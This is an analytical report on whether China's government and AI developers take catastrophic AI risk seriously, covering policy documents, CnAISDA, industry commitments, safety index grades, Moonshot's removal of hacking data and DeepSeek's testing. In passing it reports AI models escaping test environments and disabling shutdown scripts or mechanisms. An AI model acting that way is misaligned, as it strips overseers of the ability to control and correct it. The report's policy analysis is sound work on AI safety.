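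The Chinese term 通用人工智能 may not mean AGI. Costigan, writing for DigiChina, translates it as "general-purpose" AI, which would refer to the range of things people can do with a system, while American definitions usually compare the system with human intelligence. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another noted that it gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and suspected that the drafters did not understand what AGI would mean.

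Costigan considers this phrase the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI. But in Euclera's translation, the section on brain science includes a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". That is a more definite goal than exploring pathways, but it appears in a long list of research projects that also covers nuclear fusion and defence against asteroids. The government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials consider it worth pursuing but not urgent.

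Accounts of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI support the same conclusion. ChinaTalk found more emphasis on spreading existing technologies than on creating new ones. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the session concluded that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption, without racing to AGI.

These documents are public, and a government secretly racing to superintelligence would be unlikely to announce it in a five-year plan. China may also prefer adoption partly because it is short of chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe an industry building around limits on computing power, and its priorities might change if those limits disappeared. Chinese companies can also pursue AGI without a state programme. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create it. The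 evidence does not support a state-led race like the one in *AI 2027*, but it does show that the government helps Chinese companies build more capable models.

Open-weight models are a better example of officials tolerating a known danger. Despite TC260's warning about criminal misuse, Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI in Shanghai in July 2026. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, took this to mean that he was not ready to give it up despite the safety concerns. She saw a strategic reason for this, since the popularity of Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In the same forum, Arcesati mentioned media reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of these models. Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home.

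### Whether leaders knowingly accept the risk

A government that thinks a danger is remote can take a risk without knowingly accepting it. Lu believes China's leaders thought this way while Chinese models lagged, and that they considered it enough to regulate applications. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing number of AI sceptics in China's media, policy circles and scientific community, some of whom think the technology is overhyped. An official who agrees with them has little reason to slow down for fear of superintelligence.

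Others argue that development makes China safer. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, titled an analysis of the 2023 rules on generative AI "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". On this view, a country that falls behind will depend on its rivals' technology and be unable to defend itself against their AI. The argument is reasonable about foreign threats, but it does not apply to loss of control, since a Chinese system that escaped its operators would be dangerous however far ahead China was.

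Premier Li Qiang has offered a different remedy for loss of control, asking for faster regulation but not for slower development. According to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*, he told an international business conference that the world risks "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulate them too slowly.

Whether regulation can keep up depends partly on when officials act. The five-year plan endorses "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's forum that under this approach, regulators let a new technology spread without first writing comprehensive rules for it, then step in quickly once concrete risks appear. In practice, they often wait until a problem is widespread and politically hard to ignore. She credits this permissive approach with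 helping China's internet economy grow, and says the government now takes a similar approach to generative AI.

Waiting makes sense when the first accidents are small and people can repair the damage. It is much worse when the first serious case could be a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Smaller incidents may give warning, as did the test escapes and disabled shutdown scripts that Framework 3.0 describes, but TC260 responded to those with voluntary guidance.

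Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, has proposed a similar exception to the priority on development. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives. People who worry about loss of control fear those systems most, so he was not dismissing the danger. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would overstep the limits they had set. If he is right, regulators might not be able to apply Gao's exception until a model had already misbehaved.

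The third step of the inference is therefore too simple. Some Chinese officials and advisers appear to think the risk is distant, and others expect to be able to intervene before it becomes serious. The second group is taking a risk, since nobody yet has reliable tests for deciding when a regulator should act.

### Loosening when behind and tightening when strong

Singer and Sheehan argue that the balance between development and control moves in a cycle. China's leaders loosen control to promote growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten it again when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods, shown in the table.

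| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead, in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI; comprehensive AI law postponed |
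| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Mixed |

Leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy favored the same policy in the first three periods, but opposite policies in 2025. Chinese models had become much stronger, but venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half year on year in the first quarter. The government tightened some controls, as expected from the cycle. It required labels on AI-generated content and planned a central system of digital identities. Officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of the company's employees reportedly handed in their passports. But the government also launched AI Plus that year to speed up AI adoption.

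The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that researchers noticed a confident tone in the new five-year plan, yet the government promised "extraordinary measures" to advance technology instead of tighter control. After Xi's speech in July, Schaefer expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies could release. Lu's view that Beijing took safety more seriously as its models neared the frontier also fits the cycle. By December, though, binding changes such as the higher fines in the amended Cybersecurity Law were modest, and the main documents on loss of control were still guidance.

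Even a full return to tight control might do little to reduce catastrophic risk. In the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, the government targeted the power of private companies and content that could weaken the Party's hold on public opinion. The passport and investor checks of 2025 protect Chinese secrets rather than the public.

If the cycle is real, it also complicates Anthropic's case for a large American lead. A Chinese government that felt far behind would be more likely to relax its rules, and Chinese developers might then take less care. This prediction is tentative because Singer and Sheehan's evidence covers only three completed periods.

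### American policy in the same years

The United States government has also put development first. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, his administration published America's AI Action Plan, which seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

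Chorzempa found striking similarities between the Action Plan and China's five-year plan. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and adoption, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. He saw the role of the state as the main difference. Washington wanted to remove regulations it thought held companies back, while Beijing planned to build computing networks and a national market for data. Participants in an October 2025 U.S.-China dialogue also cited the Action Plan and AI Plus together in a joint statement from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). They said that both countries saw AI as a core source of future competitiveness, and that it posed systemic risks no country could deal with alone.

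In September 2026 the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, and leading politicians in both China and the United States also reacted badly. China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A day later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, took his remarks from a Reuters report and presented the whole American debate as an attempt to contain China.

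China's leaders may be taking too little care by putting development first, but this does not show that they take less care than Washington, which has used much the same reasoning. On the danger of superintelligence, the comparison may even favour China, because American companies are more open about racing towards it. In early 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called AGI "a near-term thing", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought something equivalent could arrive within one to two years. The Chinese government had just devoted half a sentence to AGI in a plan that runs to 2030.

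## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the obvious candidate for a Chinese body that tests AI for catastrophic risk. It presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their dangers. Some of China's most worried and best-connected scientists belong to it, but eight months after its launch it had no staff or budget of its own.

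The association's website appeared in early February 2025, and the association launched on 11 February at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Some accounts wrongly date the launch to June 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment published the main study of the association's origins, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

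### Members and leading figures

The Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and "network" describes the body better than "association". DigiChina listed its eight members when the website appeared:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- four research institutes, namely the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation;
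- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development, and CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

Unlike the other members, CCID has little connection to AI in particular. It does research for the government, supports industry bodies and works with the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration, or that it may speak for industrial development among members who care more about safety. They also note that "safety" comes first in the English name and "development" in the Chinese one, and suspect that the founders were addressing two audiences. This is weak evidence, because the organisers used both orders in English in their report on the Paris event.

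The association is centered at Tsinghua University. It lists the university's address and telephone number as its own, and two of its leading figures, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, work there. Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue, a public policy scholar, advises the State Council and chaired the science ministry's advisory committee that issued the 2021 ethical norms on human control of AI.

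Zeng Yi, of the Institute of Automation, has warned the United Nations Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now runs a security research centre at Tsinghua, has been the association's main public spokesperson, although she does not appear on its website.

### How it came about

Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues describe these experts as policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea until a government takes it up. The idea of a safety institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China signed a declaration about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. Several of China's leading AI thinkers then wanted a Chinese one, partly so that they could take part in the international discussion.

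They first showed this publicly in June 2024, when Chinese speakers at a BAAI conference responded warmly to the idea of a Chinese institute. The Third Plenum's sentence on AI safety encouraged them a month later, although it mentioned no institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to claim the role of national institute, and websites appeared that purported to represent it. In September Zeng showed the United Nations a slide with the name the network later took. He also came to lead a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing, which is not one of the network's eight members.

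When the United States convened an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, the ten founding members included Kenya and Singapore but not China, though some Chinese experts attended individual sessions. DigiChina attributes China's absence at least partly to its lack of an institute. In January 2025, France and India announced institutes that, like Canada's, divided the work among existing organisations, so China had recent examples to follow.

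According to Singer and colleagues, a coalition suited the Chinese government because officials did not have to choose between competing institutions and could speak to foreign institutes without imposing new safety requirements on Chinese developers. Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, offered a less flattering explanation: Chinese institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety, and the government either had not decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. The two accounts may both be right, since an undecided government would have good reason to avoid choosing one institution over the others.

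In a document circulated in Paris, the association's founders asked for ways to curb dangerous models and for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. France and India had not mentioned the possibility of losing control of AI when they announced their institutes. The Chinese text of the document is softer on one point. It calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds, which would require someone to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

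### Comparison with the British and American institutes

| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Network with government backing; no known legal powers | Government institute, founded without regulatory powers | Office in the Commerce Department, founded without regulatory powers |
| Staff and money | None of its own as of October 2025 | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Uncertain future in early 2025, but kept many core functions |
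| Access to models before release | No known right of access | Through cooperation with developers | Through cooperation with developers |
| Published evaluations | By members, not by the network | Yes | Yes, including of DeepSeek's models |

The British institute, AISI, is the best funded by a wide margin. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before public release. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), AISI published a report in December 2025 on two years of such testing, covering hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomous behaviour and other subjects. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it. CnAISDA has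 published nothing comparable under its own name.

Comparison with the American centre is less flattering to Washington. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, lost its founding director soon after President Trump took office, and dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. The United States had promised $11 million to the international network of institutes, but $3.8 million of that was to come through an aid agency that the administration then largely dismantled.

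CnAISDA has no power to stop a release, but neither Western institute began with that power. The difference is that CnAISDA has no team that can examine a model before release, although some of its members do. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both test models, and the laboratory has used evaluation software written by the British institute. However, CAICT's annual assessments are voluntary, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for companies to register.

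Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who contributed to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, argues that China is building a distributed system rather than the single institute that outsiders keep looking for. He says Shanghai supplies much of the technical infrastructure for testing, while Beijing's institutions work out which risks to test for. China has governed semiconductors and quantum technology in a similar way. But Triolo finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. The laboratory also builds models, so it would be judging its competitors.

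The CAC, the regulator that can keep a model off the market, is also missing from the network's membership list, so it remains separate from the institutions with the expertise.

### The World AI Conferences of 2025 and 2026

Singer and colleagues proposed ahead of time that the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai serve as an early test of CnAISDA's influence. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

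The results were mixed. CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an official of the NDRC, the economic planning agency, told the audience that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Premier Li Qiang, however, said much the same about safety as he had the previous year.

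CnAISDA's members also launched a revised set of company safety commitments at the session. The Chinese version of the text, which ITHome reprinted alongside the English, says that CAICT was leading the work. The network supplied the name and the platform for work that CAICT, one of its members, might have done anyway.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the same researchers published in AI Frontiers three months after the Carnegie study, found that CnAISDA had "so far taken little substantive action" on global risks. It still had no Chinese-language website, a strange omission for a body that hopes to influence Chinese regulators.

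At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on 18 July, the day after Xi had spoken about loss of control. More than 70 people attended, including members of British and American delegations and science officials from foreign embassies, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads. Yao named three main risks from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking. He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for grading how well developed an organisation's safety practices are.

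The discussion was more technical than in Paris, where the director of an industry ministry laboratory had spoken about AI in farming, shopping and health care. CnAISDA also said it would continue research on evaluation and promote safety standards, which goes beyond representing China, but its members had done the work that was presented.

### A channel to the leadership or a representative abroad?

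CnAISDA's leading figures have access to powerful people. Shortly before the July 2025 conference, Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Outsiders do not know whether he had raised this danger in his Politburo briefing.

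The scientists also seem sincere. Yao has kept warning about AI in China and abroad. In April 2026 he took part in a London meeting whose participants signed a statement predicting that, within a year, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level hacking abilities, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports.

Any influence these people have is harder to credit to CnAISDA. Xue's committee wrote about human control more than three years before the association existed, Xi praised Yao's work in June 2024, and that September TC260 described AI seizing control from humans. The experts brought their connections to CnAISDA and could have kept using them without it. Xi's remarks in July 2026 came after its founding, but Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, heard at the same conference that regulators still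 understood safety mainly as security and control of information. If the scientists were persuading the leadership, the officials who enforce the rules had not yet adopted their views.

There is firmer evidence that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad. It began at a foreign summit, with an English website, after other countries had formed a network without China. In the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Xue describes its role as representing China in talks with other safety institutes. Singer and colleagues believe its leading figures are genuinely worried about AI risk, but think the government backed it mostly to gain a part in global discussions.

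Even that role is insecure. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying the institute with technology. The listing makes technical cooperation riskier, though it does not forbid conversation. In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that a planned Chinese-led world AI organisation would take over as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Twenty-nine countries founded that organisation in July 2026, but its programme so far centres on training and infrastructure for developing countries. CnAISDA was still claiming to represent China the week the organisation was founded.

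The two readings are compatible, because the government may have wanted a seat at international meetings while the scientists wanted influence at home. So far the government has got more of what it wanted. The scientists' concerns would become Chinese policy if regulators gave a member institution the right to test models before release, or if the CAC added the members' tests for biological weapons or loss of control to its filing requirements. Either step would be better evidence of a change than more conferences.

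A published evaluation that embarrassed a leading Chinese company would also be strong evidence, since an institution would be unlikely to release one unless it meant what it said. A staff and budget for work inside China would be weaker evidence, since the government could pay for those to make its representatives look more convincing abroad. If CnAISDA still appears mainly at international events several years from now, while Chinese developers release much more capable models without its members' scrutiny, the sceptics will have been right.

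## Safety commitments by Chinese companies

The fourth part of the recklessness claim is that Chinese developers take less care over catastrophic risk than American ones. Commitments are the easiest evidence to compare, because companies in both countries have signed similar ones. Most of China's leading developers made theirs on 24 December 2024, when 17 companies endorsed the safety commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works closely with the think tank CAICT.

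### What the companies promised

The signatories include large technology companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business), newer developers of language models (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and several older AI companies, such as SenseTime and iFlytek. Two state telecoms operators also signed. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories.

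The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises:

1. Organisation: put a named leader and a specialised team in charge of safety, manage risks throughout development and use, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects.
2. Testing: have red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, test it before each release or update.
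3. Data: protect training data from poisoning, and encrypt and restrict access to users' data.
4. Infrastructure: monitor hardware and software, test them for vulnerabilities and prepare for incidents.
5. Transparency: disclose safety measures and explain what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it poses.
6. Research: study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

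Most of this is good practice for any software company. The commitments do not mention biological or chemical weapons. Their closest reference to loss of control is in the sixth promise, which includes "uncontrollable elements" as a subject for research. The companies promise to prioritize testing large models' general reasoning and their performance in fields such as education, health care and finance. A developer could run all these tests without checking whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent.

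CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, and cited the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious. DeepSeek and other signatories reportedly published accounts of their measures in July 2025, when CnAISDA's members launched the revised commitments. But the companies wrote these accounts themselves, and the commitments do not provide for outside audits or penalties.

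These commitments may still carry more weight than a voluntary pledge would in the United States. Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the industry ministry guides the AIIA, whose 2019 and 2020 recommendations became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Regulators have yet to do the same for catastrophic risk.

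### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Seven months before the Chinese pledge, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and Singer does not assume that those companies were uninterested. By early 2025 three Chinese companies had signed, including MiniMax.

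Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the AIIA's text, because the two are very similar and some of the wording is identical. However, the AIIA's text leaves out the Seoul text's strictest parts.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Throughout development and use | Throughout development and use |
| Thresholds | "Baselines", with no explanation of what they measure | Each company defines when a severe risk becomes intolerable |
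| Promise to halt | None | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risks below the threshold |
| Publication | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | A safety framework, including when the company might not deploy a model |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed | Less detailed |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific promise |

Neither document sets a capability threshold. In Seoul, each company agreed to set its own, so a company could choose one it was unlikely to reach. The Chinese "baselines" could turn out to be thresholds, but the signatories do not say what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer suggests that red lines seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it supported AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

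The promise to halt was the most striking part of the Seoul agreement. The British government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, emphasized that companies "including from China" had made it. Zhipu was therefore bound, at least morally, by a stricter promise than any in the Chinese pledge. It was also supposed to publish a safety framework. According to MLex (2025), signatories were expected to share their work before the Paris summit in February 2025. By June 2026, neither Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, nor the French company Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul, had published a framework.

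### How outside reviewers score the companies

That finding comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute publishes the index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, one of the scientists behind CnAISDA. The table gives the overall scores, where 4.0 is an A, and the grades in three of the six categories.

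| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US and UK) | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | F |
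| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

None of the three Chinese companies had a published safety framework, while all five American-owned companies did. Z.ai and Alibaba got some credit for having safety teams and signing commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Shanghai AI Laboratory had already proposed capability thresholds, which gave the companies a Chinese template.

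Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades in the previous edition of the index, from December 2025, as The Independent reported. They no longer do, because xAI fell from a D to an F and Mistral entered the index in last place. DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F, Z.ai received a lower grade, and Alibaba's grade did not change.

The grades reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai answered its survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, nor did the Western companies xAI and Mistral. Law also affects disclosure. California requires large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risk, whereas Chinese companies send their test results to the CAC, where outsiders cannot see them. An index based on public documents will therefore miss some of Chinese companies'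 safety work.

However, it is probably not missing much work on catastrophic risk, because the CAC's tests do not cover such risk. The reviewers criticised the Chinese companies for leaving the matter to the government, calling this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They praised Z.ai for taking steps against threats from models that it used internally, and Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendencies towards misalignment. In the category of current harms, which includes standard safety benchmarks, both companies got a C-, well above Meta and xAI.

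The index covers only three Chinese developers and leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot. Within those limits, it supports the claim that Chinese developers take less care than the three leading American ones. However, xAI, which is also American, scored below two of the three Chinese companies, so the scores do not divide neatly by country.

### American companies have weakened their promises

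The leading American companies' advantage is smallest on commitments to stop development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Under the new policy it would consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. One reviewer for the index thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

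Other companies had made similar changes. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also weakened its own. Russell said that companies had once promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures, but now planned to release them even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

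Anthropic and OpenAI also said in mid-2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but neither promised to do so first. They supported this only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

American companies have moved closer to the Chinese position on halting. Most Chinese developers never promised to halt, so they have had nothing to withdraw. American companies still do more of the work needed to know when to stop. They test for dangerous capabilities, let some outsiders examine their models and publish many of the results. But the reviewers found that almost none had its safety evaluations independently reviewed.

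### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

A company's actions are better evidence than its promises, especially if they are costly signals, which are acts requiring a sacrifice that the company would be unlikely to make unless it meant what it said. The clearest recent example from China comes from Moonshot, which had not signed the AIIA's original pledge.

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the ability came from security material in the general training data and from security exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both from training before releasing the weights, but kept general coding tasks.

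Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. Each model received the source code of a program, such as the Linux kernel, with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

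Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker who downloads the new model still gets a far better hacking tool than K3. Further training could also restore some of what Moonshot removed.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule limits danger only relative to other models, so if American companies release more dangerous closed models, Moonshot can publish more dangerous open ones a few months later and still follow it. A closed model's developer can monitor users and block some of them, so the same capability is riskier in a model that anyone can run privately. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, for example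 by checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

The cuts hurt Moonshot, but probably not much. K3.1 Pro became less useful to customers who want to test their own systems, and Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored higher on the hacking test, at 85.7%. K3.1 Pro remained competitive on ordinary coding, which matters to more customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a leading test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

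The company also had reasons other than concern about catastrophic risk. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned American chips, and in August K3 had attracted scrutiny for escaping from a test environment. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that about a week before the release, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot had probably decided on the cuts before that draft came out, since it made them during training, though it might also have wanted to comply with such a rule.

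Whatever the motive, Moonshot measured a dangerous hacking ability, reduced it and published a comparison that others could copy. That is more than the AIIA's commitments require, and it is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers ignore misuse. It is only one case, though, and it does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

### Eric Xu on risks that Chinese developers cannot yet see

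Eric Xu (徐直军), the rotating chairman of Huawei, gave a less reassuring answer about AI risk at the company's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. A journalist had asked what Huawei thought of appeals for a coordinated slowdown, such as the one Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made days earlier.

Xu said that American developers had more computing power, so perhaps only they knew how sophisticated their models were, and that people in China might feel the risks less strongly. IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) summarises Huawei's published account, in which he concluded that Chinese developers needed to speed up until they were advanced enough to feel the risks too, and that they might then come to share the Americans' view. He added that developers must balance progress with managing risk and ensure that AI does good and not evil.

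Xu allowed that the Americans might have seen a real danger. By contrast, Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, said the same month that nobody in China talks about AI doom, although Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have both warned publicly of human extinction. According to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan 2026), an Oxford researcher accepted Xu's premise that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report.

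The conclusion does not follow from the premise. A developer that cannot yet see a danger could study other companies' reports or build better tests before it builds a stronger model. Chinese developers also had evidence from within China. K3 had escaped its test environment the month before Xu spoke, and three days before he spoke, TC260 had described models disabling their shutdown mechanisms. Huawei also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells AI chips, and 信報's *AI危機丨華為:中國發展水平不足以遭遇類似美國前沿風險* reports that it cannot make enough of them to meet Chinese demand.

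Moonshot's experience five weeks later partly supports Xu's claim. The company discovered how well its model could hack because it had trained a stronger model, and it then took action. By then, the model could already break into most of the programs in the test.

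## DeepSeek's safety practices and outside evaluations

DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese AI developer and partly inspired the name of the fictional DeepCent. Its record is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese developers are careful. The company signed the AIIA's safety commitments in December 2024, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it an F in July 2026, and outside testers have repeatedly got its models to help with dangerous requests. Its record became more mixed in November 2026, when a Chinese safety organisation published an evaluation that DeepSeek had paid for but did not control.

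### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, in January 2025 and described the model's safety testing in a *Nature* paper eight months later. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), the company acknowledged that open-source sharing "introduces potential risks of misuse" and advised developers who use such models to add comparable safety measures to their products. Fang Liang, an expert member of the AIIA, told reporters that the paper gave more "granular" details of DeepSeek's testing, according to the technology site Tech360. The tests included some based on an Anthropic framework for red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful speech.

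Harmful speech is a much smaller danger than a biological weapon. Advising other developers to add safeguards also does little to prevent misuse, because a criminal who downloads R1 will not add them.

In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had also evaluated its models for "frontier risks", meaning severe dangers from the most advanced AI. In a version of the story carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, one person familiar with the matter said the tests focused on self-replication and offensive hacking. DeepSeek published no results, and the reports do not give the date of the tests or the models involved. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao suggest that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep such information confidential.

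If the story is true, DeepSeek was not ignoring catastrophic risk in 2025. But the story comes from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a bad result would have delayed a release. DeepSeek is also secretive about matters that have little to do with safety. For example, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives it a zero for disclosing which public datasets it trains on.

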